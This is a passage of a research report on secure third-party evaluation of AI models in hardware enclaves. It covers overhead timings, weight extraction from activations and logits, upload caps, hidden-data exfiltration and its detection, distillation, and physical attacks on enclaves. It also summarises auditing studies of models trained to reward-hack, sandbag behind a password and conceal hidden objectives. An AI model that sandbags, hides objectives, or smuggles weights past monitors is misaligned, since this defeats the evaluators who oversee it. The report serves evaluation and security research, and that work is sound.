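An enclave slows the link between the main processor and the GPU, because the machine has to encrypt everything that crosses it. Arithmetic inside the GPU still runs at nearly full speed. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes hundreds of GPU instructions. When the GPU replays a recording of them, the main processor sends one instruction per token. vllm-lens has to turn the recording off, so the main processor must send every instruction separately.

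Suppose encryption adds ten microseconds to each instruction. Each token then takes ten microseconds longer with a recording, which needs only one instruction, and five milliseconds longer with 500 separate instructions.

Further timings make it possible to separate the effect of the hooks from that of turning off the recording. McCann-Sayles and Verma list GLM-5.1's percentages separately, so these timings appear to come from a second model, which they do not name.

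| How the model runs | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave | Added by the enclave | Added for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no tools | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Recording off, no tools | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Recording off, vllm-lens attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Turning off the recording accounts for nearly all of the increase, from 11.1% to 33.1% with no tool attached. The hooks add about five points more. Software that replayed most layers from a recording and ran only the hooked layers separately should therefore recover much of the lost time, but McCann-Sayles and Verma leave this to future work.

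The percentages also leave out a larger slowdown, which comes from vllm-lens rather than remote execution. The model runs about three and a half times slower than normal with vllm-lens attached, even outside an enclave, so a researcher who used the tool on a downloaded copy would see the same slowdown. The enclave adds another 38% to the running time, making the model almost five times slower than normal. If machines are rented by the hour, an analysis that costs $1,000 on a downloaded copy would cost about $1,380 in the enclave.

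Tinfoil, where McCann-Sayles and Verma work, sells the enclaves. Alejandro Tlaie, who led Pour Demain's side of the work, had argued for this kind of evaluation a year earlier in a paper with Farrell. Both organisations therefore had reasons to want a good result. They still reported a higher overhead than the Gemini paper's figure of under 5%, and the explanation fits the timings well. The figures cover one tool on one generation of chips, and better software could change them a good deal. The claim that hardware is no longer the bottleneck is fair for question-and-answer tests, but studying internals in an enclave currently has an overhead of about a third. This would make most safety research more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

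### What the trials leave untested

Progress has been roughly as fast as specialists expected. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure evaluation in enclaves was one to four years away. An enclave could already run on a single H100 GPU, and the estimate assumed that extending this to several would not be too difficult. By the time of the Gemini pilot, fourteen months later, Pour Demain had used eight GPUs at once. The paper also warned that nobody knew how well the hardware would resist a determined attacker, and that developers might need new chips. The trials tested whether honest partners could work together, so they do not settle how well the hardware would stop a dishonest partner from cheating.

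The largest gap in the trials is the study of a proprietary frontier model's internals. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outsiders' access to such internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on each developer's discretion. According to Trask and colleagues' paper on Gemini, some evaluators get direct access to weights, but mostly those with close ties to the developer, such as its employees.

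The Gemini pilot's protection and Pour Demain's tools can't be combined directly, because vllm-lens works with vLLM, an open-source program for running models, while Gemini runs on Google's own software. Google would have to build similar tools for its own system or move the model to an open one, and it had already judged a rebuild from open-source parts too difficult for the pilot. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a common set of commands for developers to support, but each developer would still have to make them work with its own model.

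The trials also did not include fine-tuning. The evaluator would have to change the weights and question the changed model before the enclave shuts down, and the developer would have to approve the training code as well as the questions. Training also needs more memory than running a model, because the machine must store gradients and other intermediate values.

The Gemini evaluations used written prompts, not long tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps on their own. An agent might need to browse websites or attack a practice computer network for several hours, but an enclave is secure partly because it has few ways to communicate with the outside. Evaluators would probably have to build the websites and the network inside the enclave.

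Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make tests of dangerous hacking skills safer. They suggest that if a model tampered with its own weights or test environment, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the test would stop. That would require checks throughout the run, because the attestation they describe measures each layer of software as it loads and would not by itself reveal a change the model made later.

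Scale is the remaining obstacle. Trask and colleagues expect that evaluating the largest models, which have trillions of parameters, will require many machines connected by encrypted links, and they name this as their next step. In the GLM-5.1 timings, the encrypted link between processor and GPU caused most of the delay. This is some reason for caution, because a cluster adds links between machines. Developers and evaluators would also have to agree on who pays for a cluster and how to track a job that runs for days.

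*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solid academic consensus that secure infrastructure can give outsiders deeper access to models. It also describes a gap between the auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

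## How much can leak from a model that stays on the host's machines?

Remote execution lets researchers study the inside of a model while its owner keeps the weights. But every measurement of a model's internals depends on its weights, and someone with enough measurements can work out the weights from them. A host that let researchers export every number they computed would slowly give away the weights. How much leaks depends mostly on which values researchers may see and how much data may leave the host's machines.

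### Working out weights from activations

Suppose a researcher does not know the weights of the toy model that refuses the bomb question, but is allowed to read the sum in the middle. Two questions are enough to copy the model. For the bread question, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the sum is 1, so the first weight must be 1. For the bomb question, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the sum is 3, so the second weight must be 2. The refusal score equals the sum both times, so the third weight is 1.

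Most of a language model's weights are in layers that do the same arithmetic on a larger scale. A linear layer multiplies a list of activations x by a grid of weights W to produce a new list, y = Wx. If x has n values, each row of W has n unknown weights, and each token the model processes gives one equation per row. The researcher can therefore solve for all of W after n tokens, as long as no token's activations are a linear combination of the others'. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix X and the outputs are the corresponding columns of Y, then W = YX⁻¹.

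A layer with 6,000 inputs and 6,000 outputs has 36 million weights. A researcher who could record its inputs and outputs would need 6,000 tokens (about nine pages of text) to recover the weights, plus a few more tokens to correct for rounding.

This calculation works for a single multiplication. A layer of a language model contains several, with other operations between them that no single grid of weights can reproduce, so a researcher who sees only the values passed between layers cannot solve for the weights this simply. But people who study a model's mechanisms often want the values inside a layer, and tools like NNsight can read them.

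### What the output scores reveal

Researchers can learn some of the weights without seeing any activations. To choose the next token, a language model multiplies its last list of activations by a final grid of weights, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The length of that list, called the model's hidden width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's early LLaMA models had widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

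The scores therefore cannot vary freely. In a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, every list of five scores is a mixture of the same two lists, so any two different lists are enough to build all the others. In a real model, one can collect lists of scores until new ones are mixtures of the old. The number of lists collected before that point is the hidden width. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proved that the same restriction applies to the probabilities that companies' APIs usually return instead of raw scores.

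The lists also reveal the final layer, up to a linear change. The toy model has a simple version of this ambiguity. Its refusal scores are 1 for bread and 3 for the bomb whether its weights are 1, 2 and 1 or 2, 4 and 0.5, so somebody who sees only the scores cannot tell which set it uses. In a language model, the unknown factor is a grid of numbers instead of a single number.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on commercial models, with OpenAI's permission. The API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but let users raise any token's score. By raising a few tokens' scores at a time, the researchers could obtain probabilities for the whole vocabulary. They recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They found the hidden width of a version of GPT-3.5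 Turbo for about $200, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the width and asked them not to publish it. Finlayson and colleagues, working separately, published their own estimate of about 4,096.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The stolen layer is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA model of that generation, for example, the final layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond this layer, because the operations before it are nonlinear. But that obstacle applies to people who see only outputs. Remote execution can give researchers the full scores that companies have since restricted, as well as the activations on either side of the nonlinear steps.

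Theoretical work since then suggests that full scores reveal even more. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that if a model's scores follow a limited number of patterns across whole passages of text, an algorithm that can request scores can build a close imitation of it in polynomial time, meaning that the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds that one simple class of models is easy to imitate using scores but computationally hard to imitate from samples of text alone. These results give hosts a reason to treat scores as more sensitive than text, but they don't show that copying a frontier model is practical, because polynomial time can still be impractically long.

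The same leak can help auditors. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the restricted set of possible scores works as a signature that outsiders can use to detect an unannounced update or identify the model behind an API. Attestation cannot prove that customers get the same model an evaluator tested, but an evaluator who recorded the signature during the test could check this if the public API still returned enough scores.

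### An egress budget

A host can prevent bulk copying of a model's weights by limiting how much data leaves its machines. Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) argues that this works for company servers because weights are very large files and a limit on outgoing data is simple to enforce. The limit applies no matter what the code on the machine does.

GLM-5.1, the model in Pour Demain's demonstration, has about 744 billion weights, which take up 744 gigabytes at one byte each. The amount of activation data depends on how many tokens are recorded. A layer 6,000 values wide, at two bytes per value, produces 12 kilobytes per token, or 12 gigabytes per million tokens. If a model had 80 such layers, recording all of them for a million tokens would produce 960 gigabytes, more than the weights take up. The table compares these amounts with a report capped at 5 megabytes.

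| What leaves the machine | Size | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 744 billion weights, one byte each | 744 GB | 148,800 |
| The same weights, heavily compressed | 107 GB | About 21,400 |
| One layer's activations for a million tokens | 12 GB | 2,400 |
| Inputs and outputs that determine one 6,000 by 6,000 grid of weights | 144 MB | 29 |
| One layer's activations for 400 tokens | 4.8 MB | 1 |
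| The model's hidden width | 2 bytes | A tiny part of 1 |

The compressed figure comes from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. A thief can compress a model much further than companies do, because companies need the compressed model to run quickly, while a thief can repair the damage later with extra training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After repair training on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used, the model lost only 1.6% on a standard test of knowledge. They also found signs that larger models compress better, perhaps to a tenth of a bit per weight, though they did not show that a model compressed that far would still work well.

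At one 5-megabyte report a day, copying GLM-5.1's weights would take about 400 years uncompressed, 59 years if compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, and five years at 0.1 bits. A host should therefore base its limit on the compressed size and count all of a researcher's reports together. A cap still suits research better than it suits a commercial API. In a comment on the post about upload limits, defenders of the limits thought that an AI company's normal output to customers could well be comparable in size to its best model's weights. A researcher's tables and graphs are thousands of times smaller.

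No practical cap protects small secrets. The model's hidden width fits in two bytes, which a researcher could hide in the last decimal places of a table. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) develops a method for finding data hidden in a model's written answers, in which the host checks whether the model would plausibly have chosen those words. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves on such checks, but reports that some attacks went unnoticed for 250 responses when they hid only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.05 bits per token, smuggling out even the compressed GLM-5.1 would take about 17 trillion tokens, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 5,000.

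### Imitating a model instead of copying it

A cap on volume also does little to prevent distillation, in which somebody trains a second model to imitate the first one's answers. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes this from recovering a model's parts. Distillation doesn't require the first model's weights, and a 5-megabyte report could hold about 800,000 words of its answers.

According to Brown and colleagues, a copy distilled through queries alone typically performs significantly below the original. It may still be valuable to a competitor that wants one particular skill or wants to improve an already strong model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recounts that OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models through extensive automated querying. The report, which the British defence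 think tank RUSI published with support from Google, classes distillation as a form of model theft. It rates the risk of theft as medium when evaluators can only query a model, and high when they can read its internals. The report calls these ratings indicative, and they rest largely on expert judgement.

Ordinary customers can also attempt distillation, so a question-and-answer test by a few evaluators adds little risk. The added risk is greater if evaluators get something customers do not, such as full scores, an unreleased model or a version without refusals. Full scores make imitation more efficient because the second model can learn from the probability of every possible token, not only from the token the first model produced.

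Companies try to detect distillation by monitoring traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query may look harmless, so the evidence builds up only over many requests. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer can't do this monitoring because it can't see the queries. The two sides could run an agreed detector inside the enclave or limit how many answers leave it. The evaluator could also score the answers inside and take away only the scores. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff judged the answers themselves, so the answers had to leave the enclave.

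### Attacks on the enclave itself

So far we have assumed that the host's hardware works as intended. In autumn 2025, however, academic researchers published three attacks on the enclaves of Intel and AMD processors. All three require someone to attach a small device to the server's memory.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap let its discoverers forge attestations from Intel enclaves, using equipment that cost under $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Battering RAM affected both companies' chips, and its device cost under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind much of the work. The third attack, TEE.fail, worked on current servers with DDR5 memory. Its discoverers wrote on a website about the attack, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that they had extracted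 secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. They could then also defeat the protection on Nvidia's GPUs by running AI workloads outside any enclave while appearing to run them inside one.

A forged attestation is worse than a single data leak, because it undermines the check that evaluators and developers make before uploading anything. An evaluator could verify the signature and the hashes, find nothing wrong, and send secret questions to an unprotected machine.

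Intel and AMD both replied that they did not design the enclaves to resist physical attacks, SecurityWeek reported. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the new research does not change this position. SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix for TEE.fail. The companies have a point, since these attacks require extensive access to the server. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that a TEE.fail attacker needs control of the core of the server's operating system as well as physical access. But cloud companies sell enclaves as protection from the cloud company itself, which controls the building, the machines and the operating system.

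Partial remedies exist. Intel says that an integrity mode on newer server processors helps against Battering RAM, and that owners can prove during attestation which machines are theirs. A user could then refuse attestations from machines outside a known data centre. This fits the advice of the researchers who discovered WireTap, who recommended against trusting enclaves that anyone may operate. But the user would then have to trust the data centre's owner, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary.

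Intel's *TDXRay* (April 2026) acknowledged research that found a malicious cloud host could infer private data without any device, from timing and from the use of memory that the enclave shares with other software. Intel replied that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance on writing software for the enclave. Evaluation software would have to follow that guidance too, including the parts that one side hides from the other.

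Who could use such attacks, and what they would gain, depends on who hosts the machine. If the developer hosts the test, as Google did in the Gemini pilot, only the evaluator's questions are at risk, because the developer already has the weights. If the evaluator hosts it, the weights are at risk. If a neutral cloud company hosts it, its staff could threaten both. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) argues that cameras and locked cages deter physical attacks in ordinary cases, but that a state trying to cheat on an AI treaty could carry out such attacks fairly easily. Enclaves are much better than a promise not to look when a company and an evaluator both want the test to succeed, but they are weaker protection for a frontier model's weights on a machine that an adversary can open.

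### What the defences cost the researcher

Every limit on what leaves the machine also removes something a researcher might want. Researchers lose the least with aggregation, in which the host returns summaries instead of raw values. The auditor in the earlier example of sycophancy could train the classifier of users' politics on the host's machine and receive only its accuracy, a single number.

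But an auditor who receives only aggregates cannot inspect individual activations to find out why the classifier failed, or test a new idea on the data later. Aggregation works best for researchers who know in advance what they want to measure. It also needs rules about overlapping requests, because someone who gets the average activations for 1,000 tokens, and then for the same 1,000 plus one more, can calculate the extra token's activations exactly.

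The host can make such calculations less accurate by adding noise, or small random errors, to the results. Suppose it adds errors of about 2 percentage points to every refusal rate it reports. A researcher could not tell from one run whether a model refuses 96% or 97% of dangerous requests. Averaging 100 runs would reduce the error to 0.2 points and reveal the difference, but a thief could use the same method. The host therefore also has to limit repeated requests or return the same error each time a request is repeated. Carlini and colleagues found that enough noise in the scores would stop their attack but could make the model less useful. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) tries to alter the scores just enough to hide the model's width, and treats the loss of quality as the main thing to test.

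Query limits hinder researchers most when they are looking for rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 prompts. Limiting prompts also may not keep the model's hidden width secret, because the model produces a full list of scores for every token it writes. Thirteen answers of 500 tokens could be enough to reveal a width of 6,000. A host worried about this would do better to limit the scores it returns and allow more prompts.

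A host can also withhold certain functions. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the option to raise a token's score, or not letting users combine it with probabilities. They note that the option has legitimate uses, such as forcing a model to answer in a fixed format. Probabilities are useful too, and Charnock and colleagues list them among the tools that make measurements of dangerous capabilities less variable.

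Code review can catch a program that saves a whole layer of the model, but a reviewer is unlikely to notice a few bits hidden in the rounding of a table's numbers. Review also takes staff time on both sides and reveals the researcher's methods to the company under test. The allow-lists in PySyft's newer design reduce this exposure, but researchers can then use only functions that somebody has already approved.

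The last defence is to restrict who can use the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening, access that expires, logs of each session and contracts that forbid evaluators from collecting outputs for distillation. Vetting makes query limits easier to enforce, because an approved researcher cannot get around them by opening many accounts. But logging makes it harder to keep test questions secret from the developer, and screening is hard on students and small groups.

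Screening is also the only one of these measures that addresses what researchers remember. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and studies its safety filters will also learn how to get around them. A 5-megabyte cap does not limit that knowledge, and hiding it from the evaluator would defeat the purpose of the test.

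## Which safety research needs the weights themselves?

Researchers can use nearly every established safety research method on a model that stays with its host. A copy of the weights mainly gives them more freedom in how they work and lets them share a model they have changed. But hosts of private models have so far offered much less access than these methods need. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that how much each extra level of access improves the results depends on what the researcher is looking for.

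### What each method needs from the model

Behavioural tests, such as biology exams or attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, need only prompts and answers. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards can hide a model's abilities, so evaluators learn more from a version without refusals or filters. Ordinary customers do not get that version, but testing it still requires only black-box access.

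A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, such as the earlier example that predicts a user's politics. Tlaie and Farrell describe probes that measure how often a model makes things up. In steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers to the activations, such as one that makes the model more cautious, and see how the answers change. A host can offer both methods by letting researchers read and alter activations.

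In circuit analysis, researchers look for the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. In the toy model that refuses the bomb question, an analyst could trace the refusal score of 3 to the weapon check, which contributes 2, and the how-to check, which contributes 1. In a language model, researchers may run two prompts, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes. They repeat this in many places, using each result to help decide where to look next. Many also use sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret. Training one takes activations from a great many tokens, so a host that limits exports would have to train it on its own machines.

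Gradient-based attacks look for prompts that make a model fail. In the toy model, the refusal score for the bomb question has a gradient of 1 with respect to the how-to check and 2 with respect to the weapon check. An attacker would therefore try to disguise the weapon. If the new wording got past that check, the score would fall to 1 and the chatbot would answer.

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but does not show. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NNsight can express gradients, weight updates and whole training loops, so the software for remote fine-tuning exists. Sharing a model is harder when one researcher is changing its weights, so the host needs a separate copy, or at least a separate set of changes, for each researcher.

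Training new safeguards requires the most access to the weights. Researchers change the weights, attack the resulting model, and change the weights again, and then they want other people to attack the model too. A host can run the training and the attacks for them, but it keeps the new model and decides who may test it.

The table applies Casper and colleagues' levels of access to these methods.

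| Method | What the researcher does | Lowest level of access | Remote execution so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Sends prompts and reads answers | Black-box | Tried on a private model, Gemini |
| Probes | Reads activations | Grey-box | Open models only |
| Steering | Changes activations during a run | Grey-box, if the host allows changes | Open models only |
| Circuit analysis | Reads and changes activations in many places | De facto white-box | Open models only |
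| Gradient-based attacks | Computes gradients for the input | De facto white-box | Open models only |
| Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities | Changes the weights, then tests the model | De facto white-box | Software exists; for private models, only companies' own fine-tuning services |
| Training new safeguards | Changes the weights repeatedly and shares the result | De facto white-box to train, white-box to share freely | Software exists for the training |

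### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. One reason is that no finite set of questions can show that a failure is absent. They also point out that an auditor who sees only answers cannot test the parts of a system separately, and so cannot tell whether the model or a filter in front of it refused a request. A company that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers does not help much, because language models' explanations often do not match how they reached those answers.

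Their best evidence concerns attacks. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began with open models. Researchers used gradients to build a prompt that worked against a model they could download, then tried the same prompt on the closed models. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a person trying ordinary sentences would be very unlikely to find them.

Casper and colleagues also concede that black-box attacks on language models can be competitive, partly because text consists of separate tokens that an attacker cannot adjust by small amounts. They also concede that thoroughly analyzing a large model's mechanisms was still an unsolved problem.

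*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because it gives concrete evidence of how a system behaves in practice, works whatever the system's internal design, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough. Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques and did not compare auditors who had different access to the same model, but later experiments have.

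### What auditors found with different access

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden fault and other groups, who do not know what it is, try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means seeking high marks from whatever grades it instead of doing what its developers intended. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report that three of the four teams detected the objective. Access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team with only an API failed, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

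This result only weakly supports Casper and colleagues. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data. If the training data made the difference, a typical open-weight release would not have helped, because it does not include the data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the kinds of access more carefully. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The red team fine-tuned five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team, which had to identify the sandbaggers. Each team had three or four people, and the researchers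 came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and use probes, but could not use gradients or fine-tuning. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. The red team had trained sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, which made their wrong answers look natural. The probes were more useful than the transcripts and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but double negatives also triggered them.

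In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of every sandbagger. The team still judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because the same training sometimes improved honest models too. These errors matter less to an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, not whether it was hiding anything.

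Fine-tuning therefore has some of the best evidence of the methods in the table, but it is the one that trials of remote execution left out. Training on one example would be a small job for a host, but the example has to come from the test in question, since training on other tasks did not work. An evaluator would need a correct answer to the kind of dangerous question being tested, and would have to keep it secret from the developer. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a password may reveal its ability more easily than one that had learned to hide it for its own ends.

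### When black-box tools did better

AuditBench gives less support to the case for deeper access. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 models. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then investigated each one. It had 16 attempts with each set of tools, and ended each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

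With an ordinary chat interface, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text, which a second AI model writes on a wide range of topics. The next two best tools also used only prompts and answers.

Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four points on the models with the stronger training against confession. They could still be useful in particular cases. A sparse autoencoder helped the agent detect one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1, but two of the black-box tools reached 15.

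Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of what it saw. For one model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues think that better agents may narrow this gap, so the results may reflect how well a small model investigates more than the value of activations.

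The planted faults may also have favoured black-box tools. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models with planted biases and found that black-box auditors succeeded more often on models that readily stated the bias (correlation 0.79). A fault that a model rarely mentions could be harder to find by asking questions. Still, on the hardest AuditBench models to audit, no tool of either kind improved on the chat interface by more than about two points.

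The winning tools also needed more than most people mean by black-box access. They work only if the user can remove the chat format or write the first words of the model's reply. Anyone who has downloaded the model can do this, but a company can block it in its API.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues studied access alongside two other things an auditor may lack, data and computing power. For each of three auditing tasks, they trained a small neural network as the auditor, varying how much of the audited model it could see, how many queries it could make, and how many parameters it had. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices, then drew contour lines connecting combinations that did equally well. The lines show when an auditor can make up for poor access with more data or a larger network.

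The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A model that approves 60% of loan applicants from one group and 45% from another has a gap of 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the auditor 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large auditor, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's hidden layers, the layers between its input and output, reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which an auditor can already see.

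In the second task, the auditor had to tell honest answers from ones where the developer had substituted the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose each substitute input to be as close as possible to the real one while changing the model's decision and keeping its confidence similar.

They scored this task and the third one by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The auditor gives every answer a suspicion score, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. For example, if two manipulated answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the manipulated answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

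An auditor who saw only the model's decisions did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries they made. On average, seeing the raw score behind each decision added 0.08 to the AUROC, and seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details that later layers discard. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

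The type of access is decisive when an auditor suspects a developer of swapping answers. Seeing the model's activations makes swaps easier to detect, but downloading the model prevents them, because the auditor runs it without the developer's involvement. A sound enclave would also prevent swaps, by proving which program produced the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves its highest level of assurance for audits that can rule out serious deception by the company, and judges that such audits are not yet feasible.

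The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was told either to be honest or to deceive, then judged whether a statement was true or false. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The auditor saw the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

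| What the auditor could see | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The reply, without hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The reply and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The auditor did slightly better with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the auditor's network 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to recognise from the text.

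A host could supply this evidence without giving away much. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the reply and reduced each average to 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, one layer for 3,000 replies would take about 1.5 megabytes, well under the size of the 5-megabyte report in the earlier example.

The detectors worked much less well on other kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues tried them on models that falsely denied knowing the answer to a harmful question, changed their answer when the user seemed to want to do harm, or misdescribed themselves to win a game. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On Llama and Mistral models that changed their answers when a user seemed dangerous, detectors with access to hidden layers did no better than guessing.

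More access sometimes made these results worse, probably because the detectors had learned signs that a model had been told to lie, which were absent when it lied for another reason. Adding transcripts of the familiar kind often made the results worse too. A score of 0.99 on one kind of lie therefore gives an auditor little assurance about a frontier model when nobody knows why it would lie.

The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with only five inputs, so the exact figures may not hold for large language models. More importantly for remote execution, no task gave access to anything deeper than activations. The experiments therefore cannot show what a researcher gains from access to gradients, fine-tuning or the weights themselves. They do show that giving every auditor the same access would leave some with more than they need and others with too little.

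### What only a copy of the weights allows

Research on a model's internals often begins without a clear plan. A researcher looks at some activations, notices something odd, changes a line of code and looks again, perhaps a hundred times before knowing what to measure. With a downloaded model, each attempt takes only as long as the computation. In the 2024 pilot with Anthropic, one small evaluation took 28 minutes. At that rate, a hundred attempts would take about 47 hours, with staff from both sides on the call.

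A host can shorten this queue by approving a set of commands once for researchers to use freely, but new methods often need commands that the host has not yet approved.

A copy also lets researchers change a model however they like and share the result. Sheshadri and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Llama 3.3 70B to hide things from auditors, then published them so that others could test their own tools on them. Taylor and colleagues started from the same model and also published their sandbagging models. A company would be unlikely to let outsiders train its best private model to deceive evaluators, and even less likely to let them distribute the result.

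Because of this freedom, much of the evidence on auditing comes from open models, including all four language models in the lie-detection task. These findings may not hold for closed models.

Concordia AI and Z.AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to parameters, which APIs alone do not provide. Z.AI is a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in this claim. The claim is right about ordinary APIs, but not about full remote execution, which lets researchers do anything with the weights except copy them. The remaining advantages of having a copy are speed, freedom from other people's rules, and the ability to share what they make.

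### Open weights that few researchers can run

These advantages matter most to researchers who can run the model. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on foundation models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and Meta's Llama models were the most popular. The true number of GPUs may be higher, since only about one paper in six stated it. Among the 140 papers with both published and self-reported figures, 46% of authors said they had used more than the paper stated. Large clusters still seem unusual, as *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that papers reporting more than 32 GPUs remained rare at leading conferences on language processing.

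Four 80-gigabyte GPUs have 320 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to run Llama 3.3 70B (140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight) but far too little for the largest open models. The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026 and called it the world's largest open-weight model, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). A user's post on the model's download page, *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*, gives the size of its weights as about 1.56 terabytes, even though Moonshot stores most of them in compressed form. Just holding them would take twenty 80-gigabyte GPUs. The software company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for running the model as a service.

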